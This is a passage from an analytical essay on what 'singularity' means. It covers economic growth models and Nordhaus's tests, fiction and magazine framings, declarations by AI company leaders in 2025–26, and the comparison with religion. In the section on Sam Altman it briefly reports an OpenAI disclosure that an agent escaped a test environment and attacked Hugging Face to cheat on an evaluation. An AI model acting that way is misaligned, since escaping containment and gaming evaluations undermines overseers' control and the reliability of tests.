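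Aghion and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. This happens if machines do all the production while technology improves at a steady rate. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which can happen if machines do all the research as well. They correctly class Kurzweil's singularity as Type I, but they list Vinge's as apparently Type II, although Vinge had denied that anything would become infinite.

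### Weak links

The formula for γ assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers switch from one thing to another when their relative prices change. The formula uses an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks are complements, as intelligence and physical work are in Kording and Marinescu's model. Any fixed share of essential tasks that machines cannot do then prevents the explosion.

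Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, calls such tasks weak links. One of his examples is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making the rest of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it. Jones (2026), *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can do matrix algebra at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

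A product can improve greatly yet add little to economic growth because its price falls. When the price falls faster than people buy more of the product, its share of total spending shrinks, and growth depends more and more on whatever has not improved. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. Agriculture is the classic case, because tractors and fertiliser made food so cheap that farming became a small part of rich economies. Balsinde (2026), summarising work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports that if today's software tasks suddenly became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 per cent.

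That figure leaves out the tasks that infinite software would take over from people, which would probably be its main effect. Automation matters most at the end of this process. The economist William Nordhaus points out that output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but rises infinitely when it needs none. An economy with weak links can therefore grow at an ordinary rate for a long time and then accelerate as the last of them disappear. Jones concludes from his simulations that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!"

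How slowly growth would accelerate depends on the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, base their model on American history, in which machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in this model would be 4 per cent higher by 2040, and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

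Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in "Moore's Law Everywhere", the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. The economy doubles in under six years at 13 per cent growth and in under three at 30 per cent.

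Both sides accept that weak links exist but disagree about how fast AI will remove them. That is hard to settle with a model fitted to past data, since earlier machines each took over a narrow range of tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Recent progress on coding and mathematics supports the faster view for mental tasks, while drug trials and factory robots fit Jones's view better.

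Full automation might not be enough either. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing: AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". They also note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made modest gains and thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work. If output needs both calculation and electricity, slow progress in power stations eventually limits its growth.

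The chapter also models a case in which superintelligence comes first. The AI improves itself until its ability at mental tasks becomes infinite, but output may rise only modestly because physical tasks remain essential. Output explodes only if the superintelligence can also raise productivity at physical tasks without limit. The intelligence explosion and the growth explosion are thus separate events even within a single model, and the second requires an extra assumption about the physical world.

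### The spread of forecasts

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some of the forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add a total of about 1.25 per cent to output over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. Ten years of 30 per cent growth would make the economy almost fourteen times as large.

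Yudkowsky takes the intelligence explosion more seriously than almost anyone, but his growth forecast is near the cautious end of this range. The paper quotes him as mainly expecting growth of 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". A century of ordinary growth before then would not reassure him.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate Nordhaus (2017) asked whether explosive growth had already begun. He set the threshold at 20 per cent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. By comparison, American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for a century and a half.

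In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and what he calls conventional "stuff", such as labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity is above 1, falling computer prices make firms switch to information so readily that information, the fastest-improving part of the economy, takes up an ever larger share of production. If it is below 1, further progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

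In one simulation he holds labour constant, lets the technology built into capital improve by 10 per cent a year, and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about seventy years, although the rate of innovation never changes. By year 80, wages are also rising by 200 per cent a year. The owners of capital receive nearly all the income, but total income grows so fast that the workers' small share is still enormous.

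Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products whose prices fall fastest. Using American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates three of them and drops the others.

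| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding, with data to about 2015 | Stanford's update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
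| Capital rises faster than output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped, because the ratio could eventually fall in an explosion |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but a long way to go | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Official figures miss large productivity gains | Negative: no sign of them in industries that use computers | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

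Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to see when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. In the final version of the paper, published in 2021, he still concluded that the singularity was not near.

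Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence rejected four of the six predictions of the model's original version. The 2017 table is slightly more favorable, with three negative results and one ambiguous one. But the projected dates deserve less weight than the tests, because Nordhaus calculates them by extending a steady trend, and a singularity would mainly be a break from such trends. He admits that the projection is "a primitive exercise". His data also end before companies had built any of today's AI systems.

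### What the figures show in 2026

The Stanford update covers twelve indicators, nine of which were not on Nordhaus's list in the same form. For each indicator, it compares the latest year of data with the range that would have been likely if the series had stayed near its 2010 level. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and the other six were neutral. The lab concludes that it sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

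Six of the twelve indicators reached the "mild" threshold or above, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the indicators overlap, and three of the six measure some form of information capital. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, also continue upward trends that began long before the current AI boom, and the method deliberately counts such trends as evidence. An explosion would have to appear in output, productivity per hour and overall productivity, but all three were neutral. Electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual, but total energy use was not.

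One of the new indicators is close to the idea of machines that build machines. It follows a dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain and measures the share that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would be reproducing themselves without any paid labour. For electronics the share was flat or falling slightly, so these figures showed no sign that Binder's industrial explosion had begun.

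Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic than its dashboard data would suggest. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he believed a productivity revival had started. He had found "a small cohort of power users" whose AI agents finished in hours work that used to take weeks. Such a small group can make these gains without noticeably changing the national average. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7 per cent of working hours involved generative AI in mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. Even if it doubled output in those hours, the result would be a one-time rise in total output of less than 6 per cent.

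Investors are betting on more growth. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that this spending makes sense if the firms see a good chance of a boom that multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. This is evidence of what companies expect, and companies have been wrong before. The estimate also covers only one sector, so the weak-link argument still applies to the boom's effect on the rest of the economy.

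AI may contribute to growth even if the growth rate stays flat, because growth might otherwise have slowed. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If productivity started at 100 and gained 1 a year, it would grow by 1 per cent at first but by only 0.5 per cent once it reached 200. Charles Jones suggests that electricity, computers and the internet may each have kept growth from slowing, which would explain why none of them accelerated it. AI could do the same, in which case it would be very valuable but would not bring about a singularity.

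### Riches and bodies

An explosion of output needs physical production because, in Nordhaus's words, consumers may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". It is less clear how much matter that growth would transform, since national accounts measure the value of what people buy, not its weight. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and he thinks miniaturisation could keep resource limits from stopping growth. A thousandfold increase in output would rebuild much of the planet's surface if it came from making robots, houses and spacecraft, but might not if it came mainly from better medicine and entertainment.

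The models don't require anyone to leave a biological body. In Nordhaus's simulation, people still earn wages, which triple every year, and Jones expects people to work less and perhaps spend more on art, music and sport. Uploaded workers could drive such an economy, but so could robots, and the equations would be the same. The models imply an escape from physical law only if someone takes a Type II infinity literally, which would be the same mistake as expecting an infinite population on 13 November.

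By Vinge's standard, an economic explosion without superhuman minds would bring great wealth but would not be a singularity. Economists can reply that their version is testable. Nordhaus hoped his tests would provide "a running scoreboard", and anyone can look up whether growth has passed 20 per cent. Kurzweil, by contrast, has been reluctant to turn his predictions into figures for economic growth, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

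Growth figures can test the economic claim, but only that claim. A century of 2 per cent growth would refute Aschenbrenner's forecast but not Vinge's two claims, because a superhuman mind confined to a data centre or forbidden to act might barely affect measured output. Growth of 20 per cent would not confirm Vinge's claims either, since Binder's robots could produce it without being more intelligent than the workers they replaced.

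## How books, magazines and company leaders shaped the meaning

Most people learned about the singularity from novels, magazines and films, not from economists, and since 2025 they have heard company leaders announce that it has begun. Novelists, editors and film-makers turned a claim about minds into a story about leaving the body. Company leaders mostly use the word to mean fast progress or fast growth, neither of which would require anyone's body to change.

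### An empty Earth

Vinge published his novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986, seven years before his essay. Its characters have travelled into the far future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stops. Everyone else on Earth disappeared in the twenty-third century, while they were inside. Vinge leaves the cause open. Some of the few hundred survivors suspect a war or an alien attack, and others think humanity grew into something more than human.

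In a short afterword, Vinge warned against concluding that people vanish in a singularity, as a reader easily could. An empty planet suited his murder mystery, but he thought it very unlikely that the event would be "a clean vanishing of the human race". He added that such a vanishing would fit with astronomers finding no other civilisations in space and his characters finding none in their own future.

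Vinge's thesis is hard to put into a story because an author cannot write the thoughts of a mind far cleverer than their own. Vinge described this as an "opaque wall" in 1993. An abandoned city or a body left on a table is easy to describe, which probably helps explain why so much fiction about the singularity shows people departing.

The joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" also comes from science fiction. Most people trace it to *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. The Rapture is the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful from the Earth before the end of the world. In MacLeod's novel, people have uploaded their minds and settled around Jupiter as software, so the joke fits. The narrator, however, thinks the uploads are mindless programs and that no person has moved into software. The joke fits Vinge's two claims much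 less well, because a superhuman mind could arise in a data centre without anyone leaving their body or the Earth.

Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a variant as the title of their 2012 comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The novel is set at the end of the twenty-first century, when about a billion people still live on Earth and others have uploaded themselves into a cloud of tiny machines that fills the inner solar system. The hero, a Welsh potter who distrusts technology, serves on a jury that decides which of the cloud's inventions to allow on Earth.

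The book combines bodily transcendence with the transformation of matter but leaves out unpredictability. The hero's parents, for example, are as exasperating after being uploaded as they were before. Stross was not making a prediction either. A year earlier, he had published a blog post called *Three arguments against the singularity*.

### From a subtitle to a magazine cover

The subtitle of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, mentions only what happens to people, although most of his evidence is about the pace of technology. Magazine editors had to decide which of these two subjects to put first.

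In June 2008, a special report in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, gave the singularity several meanings. Vinge contributed five scenarios for superhuman intelligence. Four were from his earlier work, and in the fifth, superhuman intelligence emerges from networked sensors and devices. Hanson wrote about economic growth. Other contributors asked whether machines could be conscious, and the physicist Richard Jones doubted that medical nanobots would work as their advocates hoped.

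Glenn Zorpette, the magazine's executive editor, called his introduction "Waiting for the Rapture". He began with machines that build smarter machines, which is Good's thesis, and the economic boom that might follow, which is Hanson's. But he mostly criticized Kurzweil's expectation that some people now alive will live indefinitely. He thought the forecasters had placed the breakthroughs conveniently within their own lifetimes.

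That is a reasonable suspicion about Kurzweil, but it does not affect Good's or Hanson's arguments, which would be just as strong if everyone still died at the usual age. Similarly, the articles about consciousness matter a great deal to someone who hopes to become an upload, but a theory about what machines can design does not depend on whether uploads would be conscious.

Time went further in February 2011, when it put "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover. A footnote on the cover made this conditional on believing that humans and machines will become one. Lev Grossman's article inside was more careful and listed several possible outcomes, including merging with machines, much longer lives, uploading and the annihilation of humanity. The cover line kept the most attractive of these and left out annihilation.

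It also attached the wrong date to them. Kurzweil based 2045 on computing, projecting that the artificial intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His separate forecast about ageing was much earlier and did not promise immortality. To get from his date to Time's headline, a reader would have to assume that enough computing power brings capable software, that the software defeats ageing or makes uploading possible, and that an upload is the same person as the original.

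### Two films

*Transcendent Man*, a 2009 documentary by Barry Ptolemy, presents Kurzweil's thesis through his life. It covers the supplements he takes to stay alive until the technology arrives, and his hope of re-creating his dead father from the letters and records he has kept. It also features people who think he is wrong.

Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father has little to do with the pace of computing, so a viewer could accept all his growth curves and still think the plan would produce only a good likeness. Records of a life contain far less information than a brain scan, so an AI would have to guess most of the missing pattern. Even a perfect guess would bring his father back only if a copy of a person is that person, which Kurzweil doubts.

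In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster, an AI researcher played by Johnny Depp, tells an audience that some scientists call the coming of superhuman machines the Singularity, and that he calls it Transcendence. McCluskey had suggested almost the same name in 1998 to calm people's expectations, but the film raises them. After an extremist shoots Caster with a radioactive bullet, his wife and a friend upload his mind to a computer. He connects to the internet and rapidly becomes superhuman. Within a few years he has tiny machines that heal the sick, rebuild solar panels in seconds and travel in the rain.

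The story skips the hardest steps. Vinge expected an ordinary upload to be only a faster human, and Chalmers doubted that copying a brain more accurately would make it much cleverer. Caster needs only more computers to become far more intelligent. He also develops working nanotechnology without the long series of failed experiments that Kelly would expect. The other characters spend much of the film wondering whether the machine is really Caster, which no experiment could settle, and the ending suggests that it is.

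### Researchers who gave up the word

The people most interested in Good's argument were unhappy with the word "singularity" well before the Depp film. In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that people had "mashed up" the three schools "into Singularity paste". His own institute was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012.

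Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had meanwhile founded Singularity University, which taught executives and students about fast-improving technologies. In December 2012 the university took over the Summit. The institute agreed to change its name so people would stop confusing the two organisations, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It said the new name described its research better.

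The institute did not announce that it had abandoned the thesis, or that the word "singularity" had become embarrassing. But the name change still affected how the word was used, because the best-known organisation working on the intelligence explosion dropped it from its name, while an organisation Kurzweil had co-founded kept it.

Bostrom avoided the word for a more intellectual reason. In 1998 he had asked Vinge which of three meanings belonged to the definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used the word in many different senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead. He still discussed copying brains into computers as one possible route to superintelligence.

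Dario Amodei avoids the word too. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he prefers "the AI exponential".

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Other company leaders began using the word just as their products became much more capable. The table lists the main declarations and the meaning of the word that could make each one true.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Reading on which it could be true |
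|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon" | Accelerating change |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "We have entered the singularity" | Accelerating change |
| April 2026 | Patrick Collison, Stripe | "Day 119 of the singularity" | Economic singularity |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | People will realise "we were standing in the foothills" | Accelerating change, with more to come |
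| July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Accelerating change, or the start of an intelligence explosion |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | This year brought evidence "that it has now begun" | Accelerating change in science |

All five men lead companies that gain if customers and investors believe them. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't affect what they mean.

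Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* with a line about the event horizon, but then makes specific predictions about the future. He expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026, which they have done, and robots to do useful jobs in the real world from 2027. He also expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and "swim in lakes". These predictions conflict with the idea of a prediction horizon. He describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so no point on it marks the beginning of a singularity.

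Altman also mentions a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. He calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it differs from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Press coverage left out some of this caution. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) told Fortune's readers that Altman's horizon was the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

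A year later Altman dropped the metaphor. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said "This is the moment" on a podcast in July 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or learned to sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

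Jackson is right that the attack does not prove a singularity, but the original texts do not use his test. Good hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and the intelligence explosion would still happen if it were. The attack is instead weak evidence because breaking into a computer system does not require superhuman intelligence.

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with Kurzweil's version, which the article describes as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. This description is closer to the strong form of Vinge's claim. Kurzweil himself describes a smooth curve, so he and Altman largely agree about the shape of the change.

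Other reporters interpreted Altman's remark using Good's meaning of the singularity. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* defined it as the point where the technology can improve itself, and Axios defined it as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Axios added that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. Altman is right if AI only has to help with the research, as METR's measurements indicate it does, but his claim is premature if self-improvement has to continue without people or accelerate out of control.

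### A point of no return and some foothills

LaPresse (2026) reports that Musk made his January declaration on a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. He called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". Musk chose the comparison because nobody can come back from beyond a black hole's horizon, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind that nobody can see past it. Many changes are irreversible without being mysterious. Farming, for example, was irreversible because it soon fed far more people than hunting could have supported.

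In July Musk gave as his reason that "AI is already superhuman at many things." That falls short of Vinge's standard, which requires a mind that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Deep Blue was already superhuman in 1997, but only at chess. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus similarly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much further on some than on others. He doubts that future generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity, and he considers Hassabis's "foothills" a safer word.

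Hassabis used the word "singularity" to close Google's annual developer conference in May 2026. According to a partial transcript in Reece (2026), he said he thought people would look back and see that they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Reporters often shortened this prediction about hindsight to a statement that humanity is in the foothills now. At Stanford, he said people would realise this ten years from now. If AI progress stalled next year, people in 2036 would not see the period that way, and his prediction would be wrong.

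A few hours after the speech, Hassabis explained himself to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. "The singularity, at least my interpretation of that word," he said, "means the era that we're in." This doesn't quite fit his foothills metaphor, which implies that the singularity is still ahead. As evidence, he said that AI agents were becoming useful, AI coding was starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up, all of which supports accelerating change.

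According to McDowell (2026), who published the Stanford conversation, Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. That would mean a hundred times as much change per year. He was astonished that economists asked where this was in the growth figures. Their question is sensible, since the Industrial Revolution did eventually appear in the figures.

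### Stripe's first of January

Patrick Collison runs the payments company Stripe with his brother John. At the company's conference in April 2026, he told the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross that Stripe had opened the event the day before by declaring that it was day 119 of the singularity. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, the word changes meaning several times. Friedman says this is "the slow part of the singularity", because people at AI laboratories still hold meetings, make mistakes and need sleep. He expects progress to speed up once AI improves itself, which would be an intelligence explosion. Gross admits that "we don't really know what a singularity is". He compares it to China's entry into world trade, which made many goods far cheaper, and later suggests dating it from when safety worries began to hold back companies' use of AI.

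In a letter to investors in August, the Collisons more clearly separated their use of "singularity" from uploading and immortality. *The silicon god delusion*, a column from the finance blog Alphaville, quotes the passage at length. The brothers call the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and note that people often invoke it "alongside millenarian forecasts". In their own case, they write, "we simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", and they give the example of a huge rise in the creation of new firms.

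Readers of the press coverage could still miss this. Dellinger (2026), in *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun*, asked on what basis a payments company could claim that AI had surpassed human capabilities, but the passage doesn't claim that. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes the Collisons as announcing that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". Alphaville gives the wording as "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning" of it, which presents the date as a working assumption for running a company.

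The assumption is based on figures from Stripe, which told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, its largest jump ever, and that the number of companies using its service to incorporate in Delaware had more than doubled. The median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Stripe's revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of the year.

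An economic singularity would need the same kind of acceleration across the whole economy, and it would have to last. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found that one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. If a designer leaves her job and sells the same work through her own company, the number of firms rises but output does not. Stripe's customers are also unusually likely to use AI. The national output and productivity figures that the Stanford lab published in July showed no break in trend.

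TechSpot reports that the letter looks forward to "a quadrillion-dollar world". The world economy now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so it would have to grow about eightfold, or double three times. At the present doubling time of 15 years given by Hanson, that would take about 45 years without a singularity. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent growth a year, it would take less than 12 years. The size of the target is therefore little indication of whether growth has exploded unless it comes with a date.

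### Clark at the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most carefully argued of the declarations in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026) published the text, titled *Inside the Event Horizon*, in *Import AI 477*. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI systems speed up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he attributed the idea to researchers and science-fiction authors. He supported this by quoting Vinge's remark that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid".

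Vinge's sentence applies only when the intelligence driving progress is greater than human. Clark's definition omits this condition and equates the singularity with the rapid progress itself, which Vinge called only "a plausible side effect" of superhuman minds. A very large number of AI systems no cleverer than good scientists could satisfy Clark's definition but not Vinge's.

Kahn changes Vinge's meaning in the other direction, by reporting that Vinge expected the singularity to come from "technological entities". That phrase makes them sound like machines, but Vinge's 1993 essay refers to technology creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which could include people with improved brains.

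Clark's examples fit his definition fairly well. AI has contributed central ideas to the solution of old mathematical problems, researchers have used it to design viruses from scratch, and it can increasingly operate laboratory equipment. But these examples mostly show that AI can do scientific work. His definition also requires science as a whole to move much faster, and he told his audience to expect the pace to rise "in the coming years". The lecture is therefore better evidence that the singularity he describes may be starting than that it has arrived.

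EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's projections has American output approaching $44 trillion by 2030. Reaching that from about $32 trillion now would take growth of around 8 per cent a year, including any inflation. That is well above the American economy's usual pace in recent decades, but less than half of Nordhaus's threshold. So Clark could be right about both science and the economy without an economic singularity.

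### Merging with machines and using the Sun

Some of these leaders discuss physical transcendence, though they rarely make it part of the singularity. Kahn correctly describes the merger with computers as a "twist" that Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea. He also notes that Musk and Altman have both called such a merger necessary for keeping control of superintelligent machines. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. But if people must merge with machines to control a superintelligence, then one can exist before they merge. Vinge's remark about participation had the same implication.

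In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly". This sounds like Kurzweil, but Altman uses the term loosely. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that merging might mean putting electrodes in people's brains, or just becoming very close friends with a chatbot. In the 2025 essay, he imagines fast connections between brains and computers, perhaps by around 2035, and predicts that some people will "plug in". He expects many others to go on living much as they do now, so bodily transcendence is optional in his version.

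Hassabis told his Stanford audience that people would travel to the stars and use resources from all over the solar system. He thought this would really begin in the next 10 to 30 years "if we get the technology right". These projects could involve transforming matter, but he presented them as something people might do with AI, and his definition of the singularity doesn't depend on them.

Musk came closest to including it. At the end of January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was attracting attention, he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity". In his next sentence, quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that humanity uses "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". The natural reading is that the later stages will use far more of that power.

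His figure is right by a wide margin. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or roughly one part in 19 trillion. To reach a billionth, they would have to use 19,000 times as much power as they do now. That much power is more than twice what the Earth receives in sunlight, so if it came from sunlight, much of the equipment would have to be in space.

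## Is the comparison with religion fair?

Scholars and journalists have made the comparison in the Rapture joke at length. It includes three different charges. The first is that the singularity thesis has the structure of an apocalypse, in which a sudden event ends ordinary history and opens a new world. The second is that people believe it for religious motives, such as the fear of death. The third is that the thesis must be false, which some readers conclude from the first two charges, although neither shows it.

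Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in forty years and that only people in deep shelters will survive. Their prediction has a date, a catastrophe and a small group who are saved, like many religious stories of the apocalypse, but whether it is true depends on the asteroid's orbit.

Motive matters more, because it affects how much other people's belief is worth as evidence. The science writer John Horgan criticises Kurzweil on this ground in *The Singularity Cult*, where he writes that Kurzweil's yearning for immortality would be endearing if he and his followers were less arrogant and influential. A reader might give the thesis a 20 per cent chance, then learn that many clever engineers believe it. If they are twice as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, her odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 per cent. If she then finds out that they want to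 live for ever and would have believed it whether or not it was true, their belief is not evidence either way. She should return to 20 per cent, but she has no reason to go lower.

The record of failed apocalyptic predictions provides a better argument that an idea with this structure is false. In the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot mentions a list of dates for which people have predicted an apocalypse. So many failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, and Yudkowsky's early forecast of a singularity by 2021 has also failed. They are weaker evidence against an argument about what machines can design, because people can examine that argument step by step. Such a list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

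### Brin's techno-transcendentalism

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, David Brin placed it in a long tradition of thinking about human transcendence. Most earlier thinkers had sought transcendence through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, while those he called techno-transcendentalists looked to knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians built models of society or the mind and expected that applying them would make people happier. Eugenicists hoped to improve the human animal, and enthusiasts for nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter. Brin thought people with these dreams often felt contempt for existing society and believed that salvation lay outside it.

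Brin then added that he considered a singularity very likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to smaller and smaller groups, so either humanity would quickly become wiser or it was doomed, and "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." That is a reason to work for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will come. Although Brin also cited rising levels of education, he came close to the wishful thinking he had just described.

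In his example of nuclear power, the enthusiasts were right that reactors could produce electricity but wrong that it would become too cheap to meter. A critic who had dismissed both claims would have been wrong about the first.

### Gray and Geraci on apocalypse

The philosopher John Gray wrote about Kurzweil's books for The New York Review of Books in 2011. The Singularity reminded him of myths in which a world-transforming event interrupts history. The idea of a universe becoming aware of itself reminded him of occult writings and of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that matter was becoming more conscious and would end as a single self-aware being.

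Gray says that these likenesses by themselves "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments", and he offers separate objections:

- Darwin's theory gives evolution no goal, but Kurzweil gives it the goal of increasing order and then calls that progress.
- An intelligent universe would still be a material thing that could come to an end, and the patterns in it would end too.
- Love and courage need separate people, so they might not survive a merger of minds.

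These are good objections to Kurzweil's idea of a cosmic destiny and to his promise of immortality. They do not affect his claim that computing power grows exponentially, because that claim does not require nature to have a purpose, and Gray is willing to remain agnostic about the science. Gray is less fair when he says that Kurzweil himself admits the Singularity is a religious conception. He quotes Kurzweil as writing that evolution moves towards a conception of God, but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Kurzweil says that evolution never reaches this ideal. Cannon quotes the sentence in full.

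The most detailed comparison is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds the same pattern in four books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, the body causes alienation because it learns slowly, forgets and dies. Uploaded minds enter a new world of cyberspace, where virtual bodies are enough, and evolution takes the place of God's plan.

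The parallel is close, and Geraci supports it with many passages, but it fits some of the other writers he discusses less well. He notes that Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead of giving up their bodies, and that David Levy does not say precisely what people will do. A later definition by Geraci and Robinson begins with dualism, a sharp division between mind and body. Kurzweil rejects dualism as a claim about what exists, since he thinks every mind needs some material to run on. But he treats the mind as precious and the biological body as a burden, which is much of what Geraci means by dualism.

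Geraci also argues that Western ideas about AI result from widespread apocalyptic beliefs, and he contrasts them with ideas in Japan. In Shinto, sacred power exists in manufactured things as well as natural ones, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for robots when Japanese factories first introduced them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. This suggests that religion influences people's hopes for machines. But Geraci is comparing books by Western futurists with factory customs and remarks by roboticists, and Japan differs from the United States in many other ways.

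He says the stories matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and research funding. His argument therefore addresses the first two charges but not the third.

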